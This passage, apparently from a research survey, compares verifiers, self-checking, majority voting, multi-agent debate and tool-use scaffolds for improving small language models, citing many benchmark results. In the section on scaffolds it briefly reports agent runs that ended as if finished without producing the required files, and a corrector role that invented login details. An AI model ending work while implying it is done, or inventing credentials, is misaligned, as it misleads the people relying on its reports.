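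When no tests exist, a model can act as the judge. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The average judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. Asking more judges did not help because they tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and taking the majority decision from nine calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted to 53%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine calls instead of one improved results by as much as 4.8 points.

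A judge can also lower the success rate. One coding agent solved 32.5% of real software problems on one attempt. Discarding the patches that a model-based verifier scored below 0.5 reduced that rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and the agent had no other attempts to use instead.

Researchers have since built better judges out of ordinary models. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that judges asked for a whole-number score gave both candidates the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Their verifier instead averages 20 possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It also repeats the evaluation and splits it into several criteria. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this kind of scoring picked the successful run over the failed one in up to 78% of pairs, compared with 50%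 for guessing. Their system scored 86.5% on Terminal-Bench with this method, while a perfect verifier choosing from all the runs on the public leaderboard would have scored 98.9%.

The verifier can also run its own checks. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model call lists what the task requires without seeing the candidate solution, which could otherwise lead it to narrow the goal. Further calls propose checks, run them in the finished workspace and review the evidence. Ordinary software then computes the verdict and never counts a crashed check as a pass. Using GPT-5.6-Luna, the system chose among five runs of each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. It chose a successful run on 80 tasks, compared with 74 when the same model only scored transcripts using Kwok and colleagues' method. At least one of the five runs had succeeded on 86 tasks. The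 system also caught some solutions that had wrongly passed the benchmark's own tests.

The comparison somewhat favors the new system. A task counted as solved if any of the runs tied for first place succeeded, and a system that sorts runs into a handful of grades will produce more ties than one with fine-grained scores. The extra ties may account for part of the six-task lead.

#### Trained verifiers

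Training improves verifiers, and combining several helps further. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as coverage minus the share of problems for which the system selects a right answer. Its method, Weaver, combines up to 33 reward models and judges. Weaver needs very few labelled examples because it estimates the reliability of each model or judge mainly from how their verdicts agree and disagree.

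On four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 57.2% with majority voting and 70.0% with Weaver, using only verifiers with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The Weaver score is slightly higher than the 68.4% that Llama 3.3 70B, almost nine times the size of the small model, scored with a single answer. But Weaver improved the large model even more, from 71.6% with voting to 87.6%. The gap between the two models grew from 14.4 points to 17.6, although the large model also had larger verifiers, of up to 72 billion parameters. This is evidence against the idea that checking always helps small models most.

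Running dozens of verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single verifier with about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the compute. A verifier can be much smaller than the model whose answers it checks, at least on the kinds of question it was trained on. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports a further improvement of up to 6% on hard mathematics from a verifier that looks at all the candidate answers together instead of one at a time.

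It is less clear how well such verifiers work on new material. When Iyengar used Weaver's published scores to choose among answers by an older 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they worked very well on MATH-500 (86% to 93%) but reached only about 43% on GPQA, less than a single call to an ordinary judge.

### Small models checking their own work

The cheapest verifier is the model that wrote the answer. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.9% when it verified 100 of its own samples, slightly lower than when it submitted its first answer.

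Small models vary widely in how well they judge their own answers. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked five models with between 1.1 and 8 billion parameters whether their multiple-choice answers were correct, and measured how often each model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 89% on school science questions, but only 67% on TruthfulQA, which uses questions based on common misconceptions. TinyLlama-1.1B scored 36% on TruthfulQA, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Size was not the only factor, because an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored only 49%. The test may have been unfair to that model, which had been trained to reason at length but had to reply with a single word.

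Besides selecting the wrong answer, a bad verdict in a loop can lead the model to rewrite a right one. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using Google's Gemma 3 models and logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The models solved puzzles, criticised and revised their solutions, then trained on the results. The final scores therefore reflect training as well as scaffolding, but they also measured how well the models checked and revised solutions before training.

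The 1-billion-parameter model accepted 16 of 50 right solutions and 15 of 50 wrong ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. When it revised its work, it spoiled about as many right answers as it corrected wrong ones. The 4-billion-parameter model was not much better at judging, accepting 26 of 50 right solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones, but its revisions were more useful. In 100 cases, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones.

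The scores after training followed the same pattern:

| Model | Before | After training on its own revisions | After training with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The 12-billion-parameter model gained almost as much from checking its own answers as from being told which were right. In a simpler version of the training, without revisions, the share of puzzles the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 78%. Self-checking made its right answers more frequent but didn't help it solve puzzles it couldn't solve before.

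How well a model checks its answers also depends on the type of problem. In a separate test with 60 questions per benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly judged about 89% of its solutions to mathematics problems, but only 58% of its solutions to the puzzles. The model solves about three quarters of such mathematics problems, so calling every solution correct would already score about 75%. Gemma 3 27B judged about 90% of its puzzle solutions correctly.

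*AstroMind*, a benchmark about why spacecraft change course, shows uneven gains among models of the same size. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AstroMind*, wrote a prompt called the Reasoning Loop, which makes a model list the conditions of a problem, plan, check the units at each step and go back if the result is physically implausible. They gave it to three 8-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Purpose of manoeuvre | Threat level | Median error in estimates |
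|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 19.7% → 21.2% | 18.5% → 28.3% | 99.3% → 99.7% |
| Qwen3 | 38.1% → 38.5% | 45.5% → 44.7% | 5.0% → 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0% → 50.9% | 50.0% → 59.4% | 100.0% → 0.5% |

Qwen3's numerical estimates improved, while its other scores hardly moved. Llama-3 got better at rating threats, but its numerical estimates remained useless. DeepSeek-R1's gains are mostly impossible to interpret, because Liu and colleagues also doubled the amount of text it could handle. Before that change, it ran out of room on most questions and answered only 99 of 399. Afterwards it answered 248. None of these changes brought a small model close to a large one on every measure. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 identified the purpose of a manoeuvre 67.7% of the time without the loop, compared with 38.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version with it.

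Small models' mistakes are easier to spot, which gives them one advantage in checking their own work. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' errors are harder for verifiers to detect. It also found that models that are better at solving problems are generally better at checking solutions, so small models are usually weaker checkers too. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same in difficult, open-ended mathematics, where Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three verifiers, could not identify errors in the stronger models' answers.

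Further training, as distinct from scaffolding, can teach a small model to check answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, then tested how well the models judged another model's solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 45.6% of the time before this training, 46.0% after training to solve problems and 62.3% after training to judge solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 64.5% to about 69% with either kind of training, so the two skills seem to be less separate in larger models.

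### Which tasks let checking lift a small model

The ratio s/f lets us compare very different verifiers. The last column below gives the formula's result for a problem the model solves on 5% of its attempts, assuming the measured error rates hold for that problem.

| Verifier | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | 100% | 0% | 100% |
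| HumanEval's tests, on Vicuna-7B's programs | 100% | 1.5% | 78% |
| HumanEval's tests, on GPT-4o's programs | 100% | 31% | 15% |
| An average model judge on MATH-500 | 93% | 51% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B on its own puzzle solutions | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 1B on its own puzzle solutions | 32% | 30% | 5% |

Checking can greatly improve a small model's results on formal proofs, contest programming and software with thorough tests, provided the model sometimes finds a right answer. It should help as much on puzzles where a short program can test a proposed solution, including the knights and knaves puzzles that the small Gemma models judged badly. In these cases the verifier's reliability does not depend on the size of the model.

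On mathematics and science questions without an automatic check, a small model needs trained verifiers to make real progress, and a larger model with similar help will probably stay ahead. Self-checking is useful mainly where the model is already fairly competent. If a model solves half of its problems, even a judge that accepts right answers only twice as often as wrong ones raises the share of right answers among those accepted to two thirds. If the model solves 5%, the same judge raises the share only to about 10%. Open-ended work, such as judging a spacecraft's intentions, is the least promising because the only available verifier is often a model for which the question is just as hard.

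## Debate and voting among copies of a model

Majority voting and debate need no verifier, so a scaffold can use them on questions that have no reliable way to reject wrong answers. Most of the gain that researchers first credited to debate seems to come from collecting answers from several copies of a model, not from letting the copies read one another's answers.

### How the three methods work

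In a majority vote, the model answers a question several times independently, and ordinary software returns the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote of five answers is then right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is right 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one. The method also requires answers that software can count, such as a number or a letter.

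Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described the kind of debate that later studies build on:

1. Several copies of the model, called agents, answer the question independently.
2. The software pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
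4. If the agents still disagree, a majority vote over their latest answers decides.

In one example of debate, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly counted 595 gems, and the other arrived at 225 by trial and error. After reading the correct solution, the second agent corrected its number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After another exchange, it answered 595.

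Mixture-of-agents arranges model calls in layers. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses one model throughout. Several "proposer" calls answer the question independently. In the next layer, each proposer receives all the answers and combines them into a new one. This step can be repeated. A final "aggregator" call receives the last set and writes the answer. Each prompt includes answers only from the previous layer, so prompts do not grow as layers are added, unlike in debate, where prompts include the earlier exchanges.

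Du and colleagues tested debate on ChatGPT with three agents and two rounds:

| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate's four-point lead over voting in grade-school mathematics could be noise, but its lead in arithmetic is probably real. In some cases, every agent began with a wrong answer and the debate still reached the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not do.

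### Counting the cost of a debate

Agents in a debate communicate, but the model also uses many times as much compute as it would for a single answer. Extra attempts can raise accuracy without any communication, so an experiment has to compare the debate with a vote that uses the same amount of compute to isolate the effect of communication.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the size of that vote. PACE stands for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, a method for making such comparisons fair. The number of separate answers that use as many tokens as one debate is

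k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents. T is the number of rounds, including the first round, in which the agents answer independently. The ratio r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the question prompt and the answer.

The first term counts the calls, since K agents each answer T times. The second term accounts for reading. In every round after the first, each agent reads the other agents' K − 1 answers, and each answer read adds the equivalent of a fraction r of a full call.

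With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, a debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers. The agents make 5 × 2 = 10 calls, and reading each other's answers adds the equivalent of 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 10 more. If the prompt and the answer are 500 tokens each, a single answer uses 1,000 tokens. The ten calls use 10,000, and the agents read 20 answers of 500 tokens, which is another 10,000. A third round would raise the total to the equivalent of 35 answers.

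Du and colleagues' debate had three agents and two rounds. If the independent answers count as the first round, the debate would have used as much computation as nine answers at r = 0.5. Their vote used only three answers, so the debate had more computation even in that comparison.

Tokens are a good measure of inference compute, because a model does about as many operations to read a token as to write one. They are a worse measure of time, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. On the hardware that Wunderlich and colleagues assume, reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one. Measured by time, the five-agent debate above is equivalent to 11 or 12 answers, compared with 20 when measured by tokens.

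### How a round of debate can lower accuracy

Reading other answers can correct an agent or mislead it. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right beforehand, the round changes that share by

(1 − p)a − pb

If a round of debate corrects a fraction a of the wrong agents and misleads a fraction b of the right ones, it lowers the group's accuracy whenever the starting accuracy p is greater than a/(a + b). This is because a more accurate group has fewer wrong agents to correct and more right ones to mislead. For example, if a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75, so a round raises accuracy from 60% to 66% but lowers it from 90% to 84%. A reliable verifier that blocks changes for the worse would lower b and so raise the threshold.

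Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's derivation assumes that a and b don't depend on how many of the other agents are right. Real agents are probably easier to sway when most of the others disagree with them. The result also describes the average agent, not the final vote. It shows how debate can backfire, but not at what accuracy debate will start to hurt a particular model.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, assume instead that each agent treats every answer it reads as one more piece of evidence. Suppose an agent's belief has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, its own and four from agents like it. On average, three are right and two are wrong, which makes the weights 9 and 6, and 9 out of 15 is still 60%. Some debates drift towards the right answer and others away from it, but average accuracy stays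 the same. In their experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents also stayed nearly flat from round to round.

Even then, the final vote can get worse. A vote beats a single answer because independent mistakes partly cancel out. If agents copy one another until they all agree, their mistakes no longer cancel out, and the vote is only as accurate as one agent. In the two-answer example, that would lower the accuracy of a five-agent vote from 68% to 60%.

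### Debate against a vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on two small models and seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgements about which of two replies is better. In the debate, five agents answered each question and then exchanged answers twice. The vote counted their five initial answers.

| Model | Single answer | Vote of five | Debate |
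|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |
| Average | 67.0% | 74.7% | 71.5% |

Voting before the agents had read each other's answers scored 7.6 points higher than a single answer. Two exchanges of debate then used more computation and lowered the score by 3.1 points, leaving a net gain of 4.5. With five exchanges, the score was lower still, at 69.1%.

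Debate usually added little to the vote and occasionally lowered accuracy a lot. It beat the vote in six of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in one. The biggest drop was on arithmetic, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 99% to 76%. Without that case, the average loss is 1.6 points. Choi and colleagues reduced the loss by having agents keep an answer that matched the previous round's majority. That raised Qwen2.5-7B's average to about 76%, still just below the vote's.

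Other studies show a similar pattern. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine of them, including Choi and colleagues', covering 516 multi-agent set-ups. Some were debates, while others used planners, specialised roles or automatically designed workflows. Five of the studies compared the same systems with a single answer and with a sampled baseline, such as a majority vote. The multi-agent systems beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared against the sampled baseline. Most of the 53 had been small wins over the single answer, and only 15 had been clearly larger than noise. The other 70 wins survived, but often against a baseline that used less computation or an unreported amount.

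Eight of the nine studies used sampled baselines or gave both sides the same budget. In their 474 comparisons, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and did better only 26% of the time. This is not a representative sample of the field, because six of the nine studies were designed to challenge multi-agent systems and one supplied more than a third of the set-ups. But the multi-agent systems scored lower on average in each of the eight studies.

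Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a direct test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table shows the average number of tokens per question.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Vote of 16 | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate, five agents and three rounds | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |

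The vote did about as well as the debate with 29% fewer tokens. The sample is too small to show which is more accurate, but the debate is unlikely to be more than about 3.5 points better. Part of both methods' gain over single answers came from recovering unreadable results, which made up 16% of the single answers and counted as wrong.

Another version of the debate replaced the other agents' messages with answers to unrelated questions and still scored 55.0%, so the content of the messages seems to have mattered very little. The exchange did make the agents agree more. They were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers, so anyone who takes agreement as a sign of confidence would trust the debate too much.

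A model can also spend the computation on one longer chain of reasoning instead of on debate or voting. Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require combining several facts. They gave each system the same maximum number of thinking tokens (tokens of intermediate reasoning). A single call could use the whole budget, while five kinds of multi-agent system had to divide it. In the debate system, two agents answered and criticised each other, and a further call chose the final answer. The models came from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families.

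With 500 thinking tokens, the single call averaged 39.0% and the debate 38.0%. At budgets from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's summary, the single call beat the debate and a step-by-step team, taken together, by 2.3 to 3.5 points. The debate won clearly only at 100 tokens, which was too few for either system to reason usefully. It scored 37.0% there, against 29.0% for the single call. The budget excludes the tokens agents use to read prompts and messages, which favours the teams. The single call also usually used less than its allowance.

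### A result in favour of communication

Wunderlich and colleagues reached a different conclusion, using a larger model and many more settings. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and varied the number of agents, rounds, layers and votes. These were the best scores for each method:

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | one call | 64.3% |
| Majority vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
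| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

At comparable compute, debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher than voting. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.1 points higher than a single answer, using about 20 times the compute. Voting had stopped improving at around ten answers, so adding more votes would probably not have closed the gap.

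Each score has a margin of error of about three points. The differences between methods should be somewhat more reliable than that because the methods answered the same questions, but Wunderlich and colleagues do not test those differences directly. They also picked the best of many settings using the same questions that produced the scores. Debate and mixture-of-agents had more chances of a lucky high score than voting, because they each have two numbers to adjust and voting has only one. But mixture-of-agents also did well on a second set of reasoning tasks and with a smaller model, which is harder to explain by luck.

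The disagreement with the other studies arises partly because Wunderlich and colleagues measure computation by estimated running time. This favours methods whose agents read a lot, since reading takes little time. The number of exchanges also matters. Their best debate had only one exchange, and adding more usually did not help, whereas Choi and colleagues' shortest debate had two. A 70-billion-parameter model may also be better than a 7- or 8-billion one at recognising which of the other answers is right.

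Model size cannot be the whole explanation, though. Mixture-of-agents was among the most efficient methods when Wunderlich and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, but it scored 7.2 points below a vote using the same amount of compute in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test of the same model on the same benchmark. Nobody has explained the difference. If communication helps on such questions, the gain over a vote is probably a few points at most, less than the 4.4 points that voting gained over a single answer from the 70B model.

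### Many copies of a small model against one large model

Wunderlich and colleagues also tested whether any of these methods could make Llama 3.1 8B match the 70B model, and none came close. Every 8B set-up scored below 53% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 64.3% for a single answer from the 70B model, even though the largest 8B set-ups used more compute than that answer. At equal compute, the 8B model was about 13 points behind.

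Combining the two sizes shows where the weakness lies. With five proposers and four layers, mixture-of-agents gave these results:

| Proposers | Aggregator | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8B | 51.2% |
| 8B | 70B | 52.9% |
| 70B | 8B | 69.6% |
| 70B | 70B | 71.4% |

A strong model could do little with weak proposals, while a weak aggregator lost only 1.8 points when the proposals were strong.

Choi and colleagues' results are similar on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. A vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.3%, below the 86.2% for a single answer from the 32-billion-parameter version. On grade-school mathematics, the vote scored 94.0%, above the 75.7% for the larger model's single answer. But 75.7% is strangely low, worse than a single answer from the 7B model, and the larger model reached 94.3% when it also used voting.

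A majority vote can only return an answer that the model already gives often, whereas a good verifier can pick out a right answer that turns up once in fifty attempts. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, an 8B model matched a 70B model answering once when trained verifiers chose among its answers, but not when a majority vote did.

The size comparison has limits. Wunderlich and colleagues compressed both models to 4 bits per parameter, which may have hurt the smaller one more. They also used models from 2024 that had not been trained in long reasoning. Their finding that the larger model is the better use of compute helps only those with enough memory to run it.

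### When agents hold different evidence

In all the tests so far, every agent had the same question and the same facts, so the messages between agents could not contain any information about the answer that was not already in the prompt or the model. Tran and Kiela base this argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. It implies that an ideal reader of the whole prompt would do at least as well as one who saw only the messages. But real models lose track of details in long or cluttered prompts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with single agents in those conditions.

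Communication can add information when each agent starts with different facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates scored on ten criteria. All the agents saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. The other six favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. A vote of 30 scored only 1.0%, because almost every agent started from misleading evidence, while a debate using about the same amount of compute scored 18.2%.

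Debate scored much higher than voting, but a random guess would be right 25% of the time. Debates with irrelevant messages scored 24.8%, so the real debate's lead over voting may have come partly from prompting the agents to reconsider their first choice rather than from pooling their facts. The agents shared all of their private criteria in only 6% of the puzzles. A single model call given all ten criteria scored 92.5% and used about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens.

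Other models have the same difficulty. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a study of 15 models by Li and colleagues, in which groups with divided information scored 30.1% and a single agent with all of it scored 80.7%. When the facts fit into one prompt, giving them all to one agent works far better than dividing them among several. Communication between agents is more promising when the facts do not fit, or when each agent has to find its own facts with tools.

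## Tool use and divided roles

Tools give a model information or computation from outside its prompt and weights, which it can't get by thinking for longer or by voting or debating with copies of itself. A calculator or code interpreter does exact arithmetic, a search engine finds facts the model never learned, and a database can hold records newer than the training data. Running Python raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on the geography questions in this way.

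To use a tool, a model writes a tool call, which names the tool and gives its inputs in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then writes another call or a final answer. Researchers call a model working in such a loop an agent. Long tasks can take dozens of calls, and a small model can make a mistake in any of them.

### One task, step by step

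Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested small models on a simulated weather service with five tools. In one type of task, the model must average the temperatures on two days of a forecast and give the answer in Fahrenheit. For a city where it is 8 °C, a successful run looks like this:

1. The model asks for the current weather, and the software returns 8 °C.
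2. It asks for a four-day forecast, and the software returns 7.0, 7.5, 8.0 and 8.5 °C.
3. It sends the temperature for day 2 to a conversion tool, which returns 45.5 °F.
4. It does the same for day 4, and the tool returns 47.3 °F.
5. It averages the two and submits 46.4.

A malformed call can stop the run at any step. The requests were in Polish, whose grammar can turn the city name Łódź into "Łodzi", and the tools accepted only the basic form. Some models calculated the right average but failed because they submitted it as a number where the software expected text. A model can also repeat the same failed call until it runs out of steps. In longer tasks, early results may no longer fit into the text the model can read at once. Even if every call works, a bad plan can ruin the run, for example if the model converts the wrong day.

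Heavy compression makes tool use much less reliable. When Prejzner cut precision from 3 bits per parameter to 2, success on the main set of tasks fell from 71.6% to 4.5% for an 11-billion-parameter model, from 46.3% to 14.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 22.4% to 1.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. At 2 bits, the largest model often made up an answer without calling any tool. Laptop users typically run models at 3 or 4 bits, just above this drop.

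Very small models may not make tool calls at all. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, compared two security models with about 0.7 and 1.1 billion parameters. They scored almost the same on a test that gave credit for mentioning a tool's name. But when Santillana gave them examples from their own training data, the smaller model wrote a valid call every time and the larger one never did. About three hours of further training on one GPU raised the larger model's share of valid calls on the training examples from 10% to 96%. The retrained model called tools too often. On questions that mentioned a security flaw or a command but needed no tool, it answered without one only 17% of the time.

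Santillana's earlier paper, *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), reports that a model with 42 million parameters scored zero at choosing tools until its final training included many more examples of tool use, after which it scored 23%. Even that score may be too high, because it comes from the same kind of keyword test.

### Reliability over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is pⁿ. A model that is 95% reliable per step completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable completes it 82% of the time.

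Error correction changes both numbers. Suppose the scaffold notices a share c of mistakes and lets the model try the step once more. The chance of getting a step right becomes

p + (1 − p) × c × p

because the second attempt counts only if the first fails and the scaffold notices. If the scaffold catches 80% of mistakes, reliability per step rises from 95% to 98.8%, or from 99% to about 99.8%.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 20 steps, corrected | 100 steps | 100 steps, corrected |
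|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 79% | 0.6% | 30% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% | 37% | 81% |

Over 20 steps, the weaker model with correction comes close to the stronger model without it. When both models have the same correction, the stronger one is still ahead, and its lead is much larger over 100 steps.

The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but models often repeat their mistakes. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) examined failed attempts at command-line tasks. Both small and large models often repeated steps, ignored instructions and checked their work poorly, but the small ones did so more often.

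Some mistakes also cannot be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites an analysis of simulated customer service in which each mistake in changing a record cut the odds of success by more than 90%, while mistakes in looking things up had little effect. A scaffold with a limited budget should therefore mainly check actions that change something, before they run.

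### Three roles for one small model

*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold designed around a small model's most common mistakes. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps through 457 functions. The model often called a function without reading its documentation and used the wrong parameters. It then guessed at corrections until the conversation grew so long that the model lost its login details, and logging in again made the conversation even longer.

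The scaffold calls the same model in three roles. The main agent proposes the next piece of code. A summariser shortens the conversation when it gets too long, but copies login details and other essential data word for word. A corrector revises the proposed code using the documentation and the latest error message. It isn't given the rest of the conversation, so that errors in the main agent's reasoning don't carry over.

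The model had one attempt at each of 168 tasks and ran on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. At full precision, the model had room for only 12,000 tokens of context, while a 4-bit version had room for about 32,000.

| Difficulty | Full precision, no roles | Full precision, three roles | 4-bit, no roles | 4-bit, three roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 15.8% | 26.3% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
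| 3 (hardest) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| All tasks | 5.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 5.9% |

The success rate roughly doubled, but from a very low level. With the scaffold, the model solved only six more tasks at full precision and five more at 4 bits, so luck could explain much of either gain. At full precision, every solved task was in the easiest group. On the hardest tasks, the corrector sometimes invented login details because it could not see the real ones. The 4-bit model also failed the one hard task it had solved without the roles.

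At 4 bits, the corrector alone raised the score from 3.0% to 4.8%, and the summariser added the rest. GPT-4o classified the main cause of each failure before and after both were added. Failures from wrong parameters fell from 29 to 15, while planning errors rose from 43 to 54, even though total failures fell from 163 to 158. McClendon and colleagues think that removing mechanical failures exposed weak reasoning. That is plausible, because a run that once stopped at a bad call can now continue until a bad plan makes it fail. But login failures fell only from 46 to 43, so many mechanical problems remained, and no person checked GPT-4o's labels.

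The scaffolded model also scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-Coder 33B, which scored 7.1% without the three roles, but the difference is not statistically significant. Llama-3-70B scored 20.8% and GPT-4o 48.8%, also without the roles.

Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. McClendon and colleagues cite another study, ReMe, in which plain Qwen3-8B averaged 15.0% over four attempts at each task. They attribute the difference from their own baseline to the four attempts, but averaging over more attempts doesn't raise the expected score. Something else in ReMe's set-up was probably better, and it raised the score more than the three roles did.

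### Directing the use of tools

Adding tools can also make results worse. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Codex, a large OpenAI model, to write programs with proofs that the Lean proof checker would accept. On 26 tasks that an earlier attempt had failed to solve, the model solved 12 when it could use the checker's error messages to repair its work. With extra tools for searching Lean's library and inspecting unfinished proofs, it solved 6. On a larger set of 187 tasks, its total fell from 117 to 109 with the extra tools.

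A scaffold that directed the work did better. It split each proof into smaller claims, sent failed ones back for repair and decided when to abandon an approach. With tools available for the smaller claims, it solved 17 of the 26 tasks. A version with an extra role for reviewing proofs solved 18, but cost about three times as much.

Tan concludes that tools give the model more ways to waste effort unless something controls when it uses them. But the model probably had fewer chances to repair its proofs when it had tools, which may explain the size of the drop. On the 26 tasks, it made 56 calls with tools and 159 without them. The pattern reversed on 30 harder tasks from a cryptography library, where simply adding tools raised the number solved from three to five and the elaborate scaffold solved only two.

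In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) measured how much direction matters for very small models. They ran four models in five scaffolds on 18 tasks and gave partial credit. The tasks required finished files, such as cleaned data or reports. The table leaves out one model from a different family.

| Scaffold | 0.75 billion parameters | 1.9 billion | 4.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
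| Mingbird | 66.4 | 59.3 | 96.8 |
| pi | 17.2 | 40.9 | 89.3 |
| goose | 18.6 | 37.2 | 71.8 |
| OpenCode | 11.2 | 29.5 | 63.2 |
| mini-swe-agent | 1.2 | 2.9 | 15.0 |

The smallest model scored higher in Mingbird than a model six times its size did in OpenCode. But the smallest model's score fell to 50.3 and 43.1 in two repeat runs, and the larger model scored 96.8 when it also ran in Mingbird. Wang and Huang wrote Mingbird themselves for small models, whereas OpenCode and goose are products designed around strong ones.

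Much of Mingbird's advantage came from preventing the model from stalling. Across all the scaffolds, 127 of 357 runs produced none of the required files, and 85 of those still ended normally, as if the work were done. Removing Mingbird's rule that blocks repeated calls lowered the smallest model's score by 41 points. Turning off the checks on the finished work made no clear difference to the scores, although Wang and Huang had built Mingbird around those checks.

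### Dividing a task among several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested a more ambitious division of labour, in which several agents each do part of the task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools and total compute. In one kind the agents worked alone. In the others they talked to each other, reported to a coordinator, or did both of these.

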